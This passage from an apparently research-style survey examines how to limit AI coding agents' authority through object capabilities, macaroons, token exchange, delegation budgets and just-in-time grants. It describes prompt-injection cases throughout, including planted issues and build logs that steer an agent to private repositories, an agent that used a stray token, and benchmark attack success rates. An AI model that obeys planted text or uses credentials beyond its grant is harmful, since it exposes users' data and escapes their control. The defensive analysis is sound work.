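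The agent in the Invariant Labs demonstration was also a confused deputy. A stranger's issue pointed it to the private repositories, and the user's token gave it the authority to read them.

### Wrappers that weaken or revoke a reference

A plain reference gives full and permanent access to its object. To give less, a programmer puts a small program in between. Miller describes a version of the *caretaker*, which David Redell proposed in 1974. In simplified form:

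```
makeCaretaker(target):
    enabled = true
    caretaker: if enabled, forward each message to target;
               otherwise refuse it
    gate:      disable() sets enabled to false
    return caretaker and gate
```

For Task 2, a launcher could wrap its reference to `shop`, give the assistant the caretaker and keep the gate. When the build passes, the launcher closes the gate. The assistant still holds the caretaker, but it no longer forwards requests. A wrapper that forwards only read requests is an example of *attenuation*, which means deriving a weaker permission from one already held.

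A caretaker fails if the object behind it returns direct references. If the assistant requests a file from `shop` and receives a direct reference to it, the assistant can still use the file after the gate on `shop` closes. Miller's *membrane* prevents this by wrapping every reference that passes through it in either direction, so that closing one gate revokes them all. It does not wrap plain data, because nobody can revoke knowledge. If the assistant has read a private file, the text stays in the model's context after the gate closes.

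### When the user's choice is the grant

A *powerbox* uses references to grant access that nobody specified in advance. For example, a word processor starts with no access to the user's documents. When the user clicks "Open", a trusted part of the desktop shows the list of files, and the word processor receives a reference only to the file the user picks. The user had to choose a file anyway, so granting access takes no extra effort. Miller's thesis presents CapDesk, a desktop built on such techniques. The thesis announcement, *A dissertation on the rationale*, describes CapDesk as virus-safe.

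Roesner, Kohno and colleagues extended the idea from files to cameras, location and other resources in *User-Driven Access Control* (2012). They objected that permission lists at installation give an app permanent access and that people learn to dismiss pop-up questions. In their design, the operating system supplies buttons that apps can place in their own screens, and pressing the camera button lets that app take a picture. The system activates a button only after it has been fully visible in one place for at least 200 milliseconds, so that an app cannot slide it under the user's finger. Two user studies, with 139 and 186 participants, indicated that the design matched people's expectations better than existing systems did.

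A similar picker could work for the coding assistant. The user would select `game` from a list displayed by trusted software, then type "summarise the open issues". The selection would supply the reference, so the software wouldn't have to infer the repository from the sentence. This would avoid some of the errors that Noyan's classifier and the AuthBench models made, although the software would still have to choose between read and write access.

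Roesner and colleagues do not address what an app does with data once it has access. Their method also depends on a user pressing buttons, but an agent is most useful when it can work without someone doing that. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* recommends separate authorisation for what apps do in the background, perhaps when the user opens the app. For an agent, this would again require predicting which permissions it will need.

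### Revocation, confinement and auditing

Capability systems can take access back, though critics long held that they could not. Miller and colleagues agree that nobody can remove a reference from its holder, but a forwarder such as Redell's can make the reference useless. This works even if the holder has passed the reference on, because everyone who receives it depends on the same forwarder.

Another objection was that capabilities cannot confine information, because whoever holds one can give it away. In 1984 W. E. Boebert described an attack that works this way. A secret-level program may read low-level files but must not write to them, since it could leak secrets that way. A low-level program stores its own write capability in a low-level file. The secret-level program reads the file, obtains the capability and uses it to copy secrets to the low level.

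Miller and colleagues reply that this requires a system in which programs can read a capability like any other data. Most capability systems keep capabilities apart from data and control the transfer of each separately. In these systems, a program can pass a capability only to something it already has a reference to. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, cites a proof by Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly that in a suitably designed programming language, authority spreads only through references.

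The reply does not cover ordinary access tokens. A GitHub token is a string of characters, and anyone who can read it can use it. The PocketOS agent picked up its Railway token from the user's machine in much the way Boebert described.

Auditing is a harder problem. An access list shows who may use a resource, whereas capabilities are scattered among their holders. Paul Karger and Andrew Herbert proposed giving a security officer a list of everyone with permission to reach an object. Miller points out that this list would omit anyone who reaches the object through a caretaker, so it becomes less complete when careful users hand out wrapped references. Miller responds that other systems have the same gap, since a Unix program can also forward requests for someone without permission. This defends capabilities against the comparison with other systems, but an auditor still has to understand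 what the forwarding programs do.

The Usenix Security conference rejected the 2003 paper, as Miller reported in *Notice of New Thread* (2003). In a 2015 mailing-list message that Frantz quotes, Jerry Leichter complained that the paper answers each objection by extending the model. Revocation does need extra code, but the caretaker uses only ordinary references and was nearly thirty years old when the paper appeared.

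### When the holder is a language model

Hardy's compiler was a fixed program. Its programmers could write it to send statistics to one reference and debugging output to the other, and it would do so. A language model differs in ways that weaken the argument.

A model reads and writes text. If it receives a reference as text, the reference becomes a password that the model can copy into a public comment, and Boebert's attack works again. The real reference therefore has to stay in software outside the model. The model can use a label such as `repo-1`, which has meaning only as an entry in that task's list, much like the position numbers of 1966.

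Labels do not help the model keep the purposes of its references separate. Miller and colleagues warn that a program with separate capabilities can still become a confused deputy if it tries each one until one works. To be safe, it has to remember what each capability is for. Suppose the assistant legitimately holds one reference for reading `payments` and another for writing to `game`, and an attacker plants an issue telling it to copy a file from `payments` to `game`. The model can match the names in the issue to its labels and copy the file using only those two references.

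Miller's distinction between bounds on authority shows how much protection remains. Let EA be the authority a program will eventually have, TA the limit that follows from the arrangement of references alone, and BA a tighter limit that also uses what is known about how some programs behave. Then

EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA.

EA is intractable to calculate because it depends on everything the programs do. TA is easy to calculate but often too pessimistic, because calculating it means assuming that even a caretaker might hand over the object it guards. Miller recommends relying on behaviour only for programs one has reason to trust. A caretaker is a few lines long, so an engineer can check it. Nobody can check a language model that way, so it is safest to assume that the model will use all its references in the worst combination. Object capabilities can limit the model to those references but can't ensure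 that it uses them well.

### Agent libOS

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes software that runs agents and keeps their capabilities outside the model. Each capability records a resource, the rights over it and who holds it, and can include an expiry date or a maximum number of uses. The system separates the tools a model can see from what it is authorised to do. An agent may load a *skill*, a package of instructions and tools, or write a new tool for itself, but neither gives it access to any existing resource. By contrast, Bhardwaj reports that skills from the marketplace of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, run with all the agent's privileges. Researchers found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 listed there in early 2026.

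Agent libOS carries out a request r from process p only if

live(p) ∧ cap(C<sub>p</sub>, r) ∧ ceiling(M<sub>p</sub>, r) ∧ policyOrHuman(p, r) ∧ budget(p, r) ∧ primitive(r),

or in words, if the process is still running, holds a capability for the request, stays within the limit for the current task, has any approval it needs, has not used up its budget, and acts through one of the system's own operations. A person's approval cannot make up for a missing capability. A separate check covers where information may go, so the right to push to a repository does not include the right to push secrets to it.

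Zhang's Agent libOS gives an agent only narrow access to Git, the version-control program behind GitHub. A model that can run any Git command can use obscure options to choose which programs run and where data is sent. Agent libOS therefore ties the agent to one repository and offers a fixed set of typed operations. It accepts no web addresses from the model, and a person must approve each destructive operation separately. But if the agent also has permission to run arbitrary programs, one of them could call Git directly with the user's full authority.

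In this design, an agent can name any resource, and the software then looks for a matching capability in the process's list. This differs slightly from Miller's model because naming and authority remain separate. The design therefore limits which resources a process can affect but doesn't tie each use to a purpose.

Zhang ran 33 scripted tasks through the full system and through three deliberately simple alternatives.

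| | Tasks that passed the safety check | Unauthorised effects, out of effects performed | Wrongful refusals, out of permitted attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent libOS | 33 of 33 | 0 of 119 | 0 of 119 |
| Tools called directly | 13 of 33 | 20 of 29 | 0 of 9 |
| Confirmation before calls | 13 of 33 | 20 of 64 | 0 of 44 |
| Fixed categories of allowed tools | 13 of 33 | 20 of 29 | 15 of 24 |

The scripts test whether the software enforces its rules, not whether a model behaves sensibly, and the alternatives are too simple to represent real products. Zhang also switched off parts of the system. One unauthorised effect occurred without the rule that a child process gets no more than its parent allows, and two occurred without separation between processes' memory. Removing the approval step caused none, so these tasks provide no evidence that approval prevents harm. A further 12 runs with a real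 model, including software maintenance and a browser job with a planted instruction, were all safe and completed their tasks. This is encouraging, but the sample is small and covers only one model.

### Checking code before it runs

Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, have the agent write a short program instead of calling tools one by one. A compiler checks the program before anything happens. The language is Scala 3, with an experimental feature that records which capabilities each piece of code can use. For example, a function that writes text to a file `f` has the type

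```
String ->{f} Unit
```

where the braces list the capabilities it can reach. A function with none listed is *pure*, meaning that it can calculate a result but cannot write a file or send a message. Because the compiler connects each name in the program to a reference, the model can write any name it likes, but a name with no reference behind it makes the program fail to compile. *LACUNA* (2026) uses the same property to limit agent-written code to the capabilities available at the place where a larger program inserts it. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) adds rules about whole kinds of capability, with proofs that a computer has checked.

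The system of Odersky and colleagues, TACIT, can also limit how long access lasts:

```
requestFileSystem("/site"): fs =>
    fs.access("build.log").read()
```

The reference `fs` covers one folder and works only inside this block. The compiler rejects any agent code that saves `fs` for later. The software checks file paths as the program runs and refuses any outside the folder.

For secrets, TACIT goes further than ordinary object capabilities. It wraps the contents of protected files in a type called `Classified`, and the agent's code can process them only with pure functions. The agent can have a separate, trusted model summarise a secret document, but the summary stays wrapped too. If the agent prints it, the user sees the text and the agent sees asterisks. (CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection, also uses the word "capabilities", but for labels on data.)

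Odersky and colleagues tested this on a software project with a folder of passwords and confidential files. They combined 12 ordinary tasks with 10 planted instructions, and added 11 prompts in which the user tried to extract secrets. With the wrapper, neither model leaked anything in 131 trials. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. Most of these leaks came from the 11 malicious prompts. The planted instructions succeeded only three times, all with MiniMax, so this test provides little evidence of how well the wrapper protects against injection. In a separate, more relevant test on AgentDojo, TACIT blocked all but one injection.

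The models completed about as many tasks with the protection as without it. In simulated customer service, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher when they wrote Scala than when they called tools. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems from GitHub, MiniMax's success rate fell from 43.3% to 41.7%.

TACIT still depends on someone marking the right files as secret. The wrapper works better for summarising a contract than for repairing private code, because the main model cannot read the code it is supposed to fix. If the agent may start outside programs, the compiler's guarantee does not cover them, and only the list of allowed commands limits what the agent can run. Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what those programs can reach.

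### The three tasks

GitHub accepts tokens, not object references, so a capability design for the coding assistant needs a launcher between the assistant and GitHub. The launcher holds the user's token and gives the assistant wrapped references. The assistant must run where it cannot read that token or any stray key. The launcher can access all 50 repositories, but it is a short, fixed program that engineers can review.

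| | References at the start | If planted text names a private repository | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | Read issues in `game` | The assistant has no reference to it | Finishes |
| Task 2 | Read and write `shop` | The assistant has no reference to it | Finishes, perhaps with a bad fix |
| Task 3 | Read and write `site` | The assistant has no reference to it | Stops when the fault leads to `payments` |

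Task 3 stops safely because the name `payments` in the build log carries no authority, whether it comes from a real error message or an attacker. The narrow attribute rule also blocked the assistant here, but the capability design makes access simpler to grant. Adding one reference to the assistant's list gives it access to `payments` without changing a policy or issuing a broader token.

The assistant has to get a reference to `payments` from something that already holds one. The user could select the repository in a picker, but only if they are present. As with attribute rules, an approved list of dependencies could cover some cases without the user, with the launcher handing over read-only references to the repositories on the list. For any other repository, the launcher would have to judge the assistant's request. If it grants every request, it becomes a confused deputy itself, using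 the user's authority on behalf of whoever wrote the build log.

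## How can an agent pass on part of its authority without passing on all of it?

An agent can delegate part of its work, as when the coding assistant in Task 1 starts a sub-agent to read the issues in `game`. If the assistant shares its own token, the sub-agent can reach all 50 repositories, and an attacker who plants an instruction in an issue can exploit that access. Within one system, the assistant can limit the sub-agent's authority by putting a wrapper around the reference it passes on. Between systems that don't share this wrapper software, the credential itself has to include the limits.

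### A chain that can only narrow

Under the *attenuation rule*, an agent's permissions must be a subset of the permissions held by whoever delegated to it. Let P<sub>0</sub> be the user's permissions and P<sub>i</sub> those of the i-th agent in a chain. The rule requires

P<sub>i+1</sub> ⊆ P<sub>i</sub> for every i.

Therefore, no agent in the chain can have a permission the user lacks, however long the chain is. The proof is by induction. P<sub>0</sub> is a subset of itself. If P<sub>n</sub> ⊆ P<sub>0</sub>, then everything in P<sub>n+1</sub> is also in P<sub>n</sub>, by the rule, and therefore in P<sub>0</sub>. The same argument works from any point in the chain, so a sub-agent limited to reading `game` cannot give its own sub-agent access to `payments`.

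Software can guarantee the rule by taking an intersection at every step. If a delegator requests the set Q for its sub-agent, the sub-agent receives P<sub>i</sub> ∩ Q, so requesting permissions the delegator lacks gains nothing. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, calculates an agent's permissions as the intersection of all the sets along its chain, leaving out any that have expired. Tallam also wants every step to remove something, although the basic rule allows a delegator to pass on everything it has.

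The proof covers the sub-agent's permissions but not its authority, because the sub-agent may find a stray key, as the PocketOS agent did, or get the delegator to act for it. For example, if a planted issue misleads the sub-agent, the summary it returns can mislead the assistant, which still holds the broad token.

### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token whose authority the holder can narrow without contacting the service that issued it. The token relies on a *keyed hash*, H(key, message), which turns a secret key and a message into a short string. Nobody can compute the string without the key or recover the key from the string.

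GitHub's tokens don't work this way, but the launcher that holds the user's GitHub token could issue macaroons to the assistant and check them before forwarding requests. The launcher keeps a secret root key K and gives the assistant an identifier, `id`, with a first signature, s0. At 10:00 the assistant wants a sub-agent to read `game` for ten minutes, so it adds three restrictions, or *caveats*:

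```
s0 = H(K, id)
s1 = H(s0, "repository = game")
s2 = H(s1, "operation = read")
s3 = H(s2, "time < 10:10")
```

Each signature is the key for the next. The assistant passes on the identifier, the three caveats and s3, but keeps s0 and discards s1 and s2. When the sub-agent makes a request, the launcher uses the identifier to find K, repeats the four calculations and compares the result with s3. It then checks each caveat against the request.

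The sub-agent can't delete the time limit because it would need s2, which it can't recover from s3. If it changes `game` to `payments`, the launcher calculates a different final signature and refuses the request. It can add "repository = payments" and compute a valid new signature, but this doesn't help, because a request must satisfy every caveat and no request can concern both repositories. López-Alt studied the method formally in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (2013), and Birgisson and colleagues report that she proved three versions of it secure.

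Narrowing a macaroon is fast. On the server that Birgisson and colleagues used, one keyed hash took 2.8 microseconds, compared with 458 for a signature using RSA, a common public-key method. Either delay is negligible for an agent that waits seconds for each reply from a language model. The ability to narrow tokens offline matters more than the speed, because it lets the assistant create a separate token for every sub-task without asking anyone.

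The assistant can also fail to narrow the macaroon before passing it on. The cryptography doesn't stop it from handing over s0, and a planted instruction might cause it to do so. A macaroon is a *bearer* token, meaning anyone who obtains a copy can use it, so software outside the model should store it and do the narrowing.

### Asking a server for a narrower token

OAuth handles delegation through a server. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines *token exchange*, in which a program sends an authorisation server a token representing the user and can add one representing the agent that will act. The program may also request particular scopes and name the services where it will use the new token. The server decides whether to issue that token and what it allows. The RFC's worked example is a token for one backend service that lasts one minute.

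The server can apply company policy at each delegation, whereas a macaroon's holder could delegate without applying it. But the server has to be online for every delegation, and the standard does not require the new token to be narrower than the old one. A request can also cover too much, because the token applies every requested scope to every requested service. If GitHub treated each repository as a separate service, an assistant that asked for one token to read `site` and write to `shop` would be asking to read and write both. Requesting two separate tokens would avoid this.

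Token exchange distinguishes *impersonation*, where the receiving service sees only the user, from *delegation*, where the token names both the user and the agent acting for them. A delegation token can also list earlier agents in the chain, but Jones and colleagues specify that these names are informational and that services must not base access decisions on them. If the issuing server grants too broad a token at the third step, the receiving service therefore can't use the second agent's narrower access to correct the mistake. The issuing server has to apply the attenuation rule each time it issues a token.

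### Letting anyone check the token

Only the service that issued a macaroon can check it, because checking requires the root key, and anyone with that key can also forge tokens. This works if the launcher does all the checking. But if a company's agents use one token at a dozen internal services, each service needs the root key, and an attacker who broke into any of them could issue tokens for the rest.

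Biscuit, an open-source token format, avoids this by using public-key signatures. The issuer signs a first block of permissions with a private key that it never shares. The block includes a new public key, and the matching private key travels with the token. The holder uses that key to sign a second block, which contains restrictions and another new public key, then passes on the token with only the newest private key. Any service that knows the issuer's public key can check the whole chain but cannot create tokens. Birgisson and colleagues had outlined a similar public-key version of macaroons and warned that creating new keys was slow.

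| | Who narrows the token | Who must be online to narrow it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaroon | The holder | Only the holder | The service that issued it |
| OAuth token exchange | The authorisation server | The authorisation server | Depends on the token format |
| Biscuit | The holder | Only the holder | Anyone with the issuer's public key |

For the coding assistant, macaroons and Biscuit would work about equally well, because every request goes through one launcher. Biscuit has a clearer advantage when several organisations have to check the same delegation.

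### Proving who delegated to the agent

A narrow token still might not show a service that an agent is using it, or for whom. *Authenticated delegation* adds that evidence. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, a common system for logging in, with three linked tokens:

- The *user's ID token*, which already exists, identifies the person.
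- An *agent-ID token* identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
- A *delegation token*, signed by the user, refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and until when.

A service that receives these credentials can confirm that it is dealing with an agent, whom the agent represents and what that person allowed. South and colleagues give the example of a doctor's agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The agent can't process video, so it bases a diagnosis on text alone and ignores a specialist's recorded assessment. If the credential had stated the agent's limits, the portal could have asked a person to review the recording.

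South and colleagues propose writing the enforceable limits as lists of resources, since ordinary software can check those reliably. A user could say that the agent may work in the folders about "projectAlpha" but not in the financial ones. A language model would turn that into rules for the user to review. As with other policies written by models, the rules may contain mistakes. If the user misses a wrong folder in the list and signs, the delegation is valid and covers that folder too. South and colleagues leave testing the translation to future work.

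Adoption is still early. Nagabhushanaradhya (2025), in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0*, proposes standard fields for agent identities and delegation chains. But *AI Identity* (2026) finds that no widely deployed token format lets a service cryptographically verify an explicit delegation chain. It also warns that unmodified OAuth pushes developers to either replay the user's token, as the coding assistant does, or use broad permanent keys.

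### Delegation budgets

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, adds quantities to the attenuation rule. Software outside the model keeps a signed record for each session and narrows it at every delegation. The sub-agent gets only the resources, types of action and classes of data that both its delegator and its own role allow, while prohibitions accumulate. Each agent also has a budget with six ceilings:

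- the number of further delegations
- the total blast radius
- the number of irreversible effects
- the sensitivity of the data
- the mixing of different domains
- the cost of computing

To calculate the blast radius, an administrator gives each resource r a damage score from 0 to 1, called blast(r). If R is the set of resources an agent may use, β<sub>max</sub> its ceiling and β<sub>used</sub> the amount already spent, the agent can reach

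{ r ∈ R : blast(r) ≤ β<sub>max</sub> − β<sub>used</sub> },

or in words, the permitted resources whose scores fit within the remaining budget. Suppose `payments` scores 0.6 and the ceiling is 1. Once the agents have spent 0.5, a sub-agent cannot touch `payments` even if its list of resources includes it.

Muruaga proves by induction that this set never grows from one agent to the next. The sub-agent's list of resources is no longer than its delegator's, its ceiling is no higher, and it starts with at least as much already spent. The last condition is needed because a sub-agent with a fresh budget could reach resources that its delegator no longer could. The set can stay the same size, though, so damage is smaller further down the chain only if someone configures tighter limits there.

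Only 99 of the evaluation's 3,154 cases test delegation chains directly. These are scripted scenarios with two to eight steps, and all gave the expected result. They show that the code follows its rules, but they don't show whether a model would delegate sensibly.

Most of the other cases test attacks on tool-using agents. InjecAgent is a benchmark of such attacks, and AgentDojo is the benchmark used to test Progent and FORGE. In the tests below, Muruaga assumed that the attack on the model had already succeeded, and had the model attempt the harmful call directly.

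| Attack | Success without the system | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo, sending data out | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, other manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The 0% results come mostly from a ban on harmful combinations of permitted calls, rather than from narrowing permissions along a chain. Lifting the ban on one pair of calls raised data theft on InjecAgent from 0% to 39.9%. The direct-harm result is more informative about narrowing, because most of those attacks needed only one call that the agent had permission to make. Limiting a sub-agent to a subset of the delegating agent's permissions cannot stop it from misusing a permission it needs.

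The protection also reduced autonomy. Across 949 AgentDojo cases, the share of user tasks completed fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve sensitive actions, and by 13.9 points when the system refused them all. The larger drop is closer to what we would see with an unattended agent. The design blocked 23 of the 24 attack variants Muruaga wrote against it. The other succeeded because it split the theft between two sessions, and the system keeps a separate record for each session.

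### One purchase, two sub-agents

Muruaga's proof follows a single path from the user to a sub-agent. Several sub-agents working at the same time can together exceed the authority of the agent that delegated to them, even if none does so alone. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent that may buy one item allows two purchasing agents to buy one each, so together they can buy two.

The attenuation rule does not limit how many times sub-agents can use a permission in total, because it compares sets of permissions, and copying a permission does not use it up. A caveat limiting a macaroon to one purchase would not help by itself, since two sub-agents could each present a copy of the same macaroon. Enforcing the limit also requires a shared count of purchases.

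The count can still fail if checking it and changing it are separate steps. Agents A and B might both see one purchase remaining before either has bought anything, and both go ahead. Zhou and Zhang therefore require the system to check the remaining quantity and reserve it in one indivisible step, so that once A has reserved the last purchase, B finds none left. The coding assistant would need the same arrangement if the user allowed it to publish one release and several sub-agents were working on the code.

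Retries can also break a limit. Suppose A's purchase request times out even though the shop has processed it. If A tries again, the user may get two items. Ordinary software attaches the same identifier to every attempt so that the shop can recognise a repeat. But an agent may change its plan after the timeout, for example by splitting the order or using another tool, and the new request looks like a different operation. The system should keep the item reserved until someone finds out what happened to the original request, even though this may hold up legitimate work.

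### A limit lost on the way to the credential

Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send one approved summary to Alice. The system's policy correctly records both the content and the recipient, but the only permission it can put in the credential is "send mail". The mail service finds the credential valid and would deliver any message to anyone.

Let P be the policy the user approved, M(P) the credentials and checks that put it into practice, and E(M(P)) the effects they allow, described in the policy's own terms. Preserving the user's limits requires

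E(M(P)) ⊆ allowed(P),

or in words, the system must not let through anything the policy forbids. The attenuation rule doesn't ensure this. An assistant that can read and send mail could give a sub-agent permission only to send it, which is a proper subset, and the sub-agent could still write to Bob. The same thing happens if a user approves reading the issues in `game` and the assistant receives GitHub's `repo` scope.

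One remedy is to name the allowed recipient in the credential and have the mail service check each message against it. Macaroons suit this because their caveats can hold any condition the service can evaluate. In Birgisson and colleagues' procedure, a service accepts a request only if it has confirmed every caveat, so it rejects any request with a caveat it doesn't understand. If the mail service can't check recipients, an intermediary that holds the credential has to do so before forwarding the message.

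That intermediary needs an accurate account of what each tool does. Zhou and Zhang suggest *effect contracts*, which list the resources a tool may access, the data it may send, who may receive them and what it may change. The intermediary will block useful work if a contract lists too much, and miss violations if it leaves an effect out. Contracts also go out of date. For example, a tool may start forwarding data to an outside company, which the user's grant doesn't cover, without any change to its name or inputs.

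### Withdrawing a grant from a chain

If the user cancels Task 2 while a sub-agent is still repairing `shop`, how the sub-agent got its credential determines whether it has to stop.

With token exchange, the new token can stay valid after the original no longer is. Jones and colleagues explain that the exchange doesn't closely link the two tokens, and that the standard doesn't generally pass on a revocation from one to the other. An authorisation server can add that feature, but a company has to check that its server has it.

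The launcher can revoke macaroons by deleting their root key, which invalidates every token derived from it. This also cuts off sub-agents working on other tasks under the same key, so each task should have its own key. Alternatively, the assistant can add what Birgisson and colleagues call a *third-party caveat*, which requires fresh confirmation from another service that the task is still open. This can stop one sub-agent without affecting the others, but the service must be online whenever the sub-agent needs a new confirmation. Biscuit tokens can expire automatically, but revoking one early requires a separate record, such as a list of cancelled tokens.

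Some sub-agents serve more than one delegator. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, which treats delegations as links in a network and keeps a shared agent's access as long as one independent path to it remains valid, so cancelling one user's task doesn't interrupt another's.

A sub-agent may also need restricting when nobody has withdrawn its grant, for example because its delegator has been compromised. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, separate the permissions an agent received, D, from those it can use at time t, E(t), and require

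E(t) ⊆ D.

If a monitor reports that the assistant has read a planted instruction, E(t) can shrink for the sub-agents that depend on it, while unrelated ones continue. A warning about a sub-agent can also restrict the part of its delegator's work that relies on that sub-agent. If required security information is missing, the system refuses the request. The design relies on something else to detect the compromise. Khan and Syed support the design with worked examples, not experiments.

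Even a revocation that reaches every agent at once can't undo what they have already done. Zhou and Zhang distinguish several stages of an operation:

| When the user revokes the grant | What revocation achieves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sub-agent reads a file | Blocks the read | Nothing to undo |
| After it reads the file | Blocks further reads | The text in the model's context and any saved copies |
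| After it submits a change | Blocks further changes | The submitted change, unless the service can cancel it |
| After a request times out | Blocks a retry | Uncertainty about whether the original request succeeded |
| After someone receives the data | Blocks further messages | The recipient's copy |

At each later stage, the remedy depends more on other parties. The launcher can block a read by itself, but cancelling a submitted change requires GitHub's cooperation, and nobody can take back a private file once someone has received it. Short-lived tokens at least limit how long a forgotten sub-agent can keep working.

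### When the delegator does not know what the work needs

All these mechanisms rely on the delegator being able to choose a suitable subset of its authority. But in Task 3, an assistant that delegates the repair of `site` knows no more about `payments` than the user did.

The delegator can still guarantee that the sub-agent gets nothing the delegator lacks, but not that it gets enough, and the risk of a missing permission grows with the length of the chain. If each delegator had a one in ten chance of leaving out something the work needs, and these errors were independent, a chain of three delegations would pass on everything necessary only 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or about 73%, of the time. A delegator can avoid such failures by passing on everything it has, which satisfies the attenuation rule but does not reduce the blast radius.

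Software can help choose which permissions to pass on. Zhou and Zhang describe a system by El Helou and colleagues that issues tokens whose scopes match the meaning of the task. It has the same problem as a classifier that reads the user's request, because the description of a sub-task contains only what the delegator already knows. If the delegator chooses the wrong permissions, cryptography can stop a later agent from adding to them but can't correct the choice.

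Delegating narrowly and letting the sub-agent request more access is therefore safer. If the assistant holds a macaroon covering both repositories, it can derive a second token for reading `payments` without interrupting the user. But the request may have originated in a planted build log, and the assistant judges it with the same kind of model that the log may have misled. If the assistant holds a token only for `site`, it cannot grant access to `payments` by mistake, and the request has to go to someone further up the chain who can.

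## Can an agent start with little and be granted more as it works?

A *just-in-time grant* gives an agent a permission when the need arises and withdraws it soon afterwards, so nobody has to predict that repairing the fault in `site` will involve `payments`. When the coding assistant traces the fault to `payments`, it requests access and waits while a person or a program decides whether to grant it.

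The usual alternative is to give an agent broad permissions and tighten them later. According to an executive at the security vendor Illumio, organisations plan to restrict a new agent once they understand it better, but "that day rarely comes" (Zorz, 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*).

### From request to expiry

In Task 3, a just-in-time grant would work like this:

1. *Request.* The assistant holds a token for `site` and tries to read `payments`. The service refuses and names the missing permission.
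2. *Decision.* A person, a fixed rule or a classifier decides whether to allow the read.
3. *Credential.* A trusted issuer creates a token that can read `payments` and nothing else, valid for 20 minutes.
4. *Use.* Software outside the model attaches the token to the assistant's requests, and GitHub checks it each time.
5. *Expiry.* The token stops working after 20 minutes, or sooner if someone revokes it.

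GitHub already provides most of what is needed to issue an agent limited, temporary credentials. Parkinson and colleagues point out that an app registered with GitHub can obtain tokens that cover only named repositories and permissions and expire after an hour. Ending access sooner requires revoking the token or sending the agent's requests through an intermediary that can stop forwarding them.

The Model Context Protocol, which connects the assistant to GitHub, now includes a similar exchange. Its changelog (2025) lists incremental consent to scopes among that November's major changes, and its *Authorization* (2026) sets out the current rules. The agent's software should begin with the scopes needed for basic functions. If it later attempts an operation that its token doesn't cover, the server should refuse with the error `insufficient_scope` and list every scope the operation needs, so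 the user doesn't have to consent several times for one operation. The software then requests a new token and retries, but only a few times.

Under these rules, scopes build up. Each new request combines the scopes the software asked for earlier with the ones it has just found missing, so that it doesn't lose access it may still need. An assistant that reads issues, then edits code, then publishes a release ends up asking for one token that allows all three. The exchange has no step for giving a scope back.

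An agent can also start with broad permissions. If the server's first refusal doesn't name any scopes, the software requests every scope the server advertises. Model Context Protocol's *security best practices* explain that general-purpose software usually doesn't know enough to choose among them. Requesting them all does little harm if the server advertises only basic scopes, but the same guidance warns that some servers advertise every scope they have and so issue very powerful tokens.

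The exchange might change nothing for the coding assistant. The rules apply to servers reached over the web, while a server running on the user's own machine takes its credentials from that machine, which may already hold the broad token. And if the missing scope is `repo`, approving it for work on `payments` gives the assistant access to all 50 repositories.

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends giving agents credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes, each with a *session policy* that narrows the agent's role to the current task. It also recommends a *permission boundary*, which caps the agent's permissions even if someone later loosens its other policies. When an operation needs more, a request system grants the extra permission and revokes it once the operation or the session ends.

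AWS also warns against widening an agent's permissions after every access error without checking whether the agent should have had access. Teams rarely revoke the added permissions, so these permissions accumulate. In Task 3, the error message can't show whether a real fault or a planted instruction led the agent to `payments`.

### When a person decides

An agent can ask the user for more permissions as it works, since the user knows what the task is for, but users may approve nearly every request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

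Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the whole plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of requests for single permissions. They may pay more attention when they are asked rarely and told what the agent intends to do.

An experiment gives more direct evidence of inattention. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Developers protecting real projects might do better, since the testers had no code of their own at stake, but the low stakes wouldn't explain why the rate fell as testers saw more prompts.

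Researchers noticed similar behaviour before agents existed. Roesner and colleagues objected to pop-up questions in 2012 because people learn to dismiss them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) also cites earlier research that found people may overlook or misunderstand permissions.

Yan had 113 people with no software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and blocked about 40%. This group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the rules sent back to them.

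Some of those approvals were reasonable, such as letting the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which most participants allowed. But between 35% and 54%, depending on the group, also let it read private messages. Yan described every action in plain language, whereas a coding agent often shows the user a command without explaining it.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) explains why a command can be hard to judge, giving the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the study's 290 reports. In 80 of them, the agent's actions went through automatically, and some users had chosen this to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

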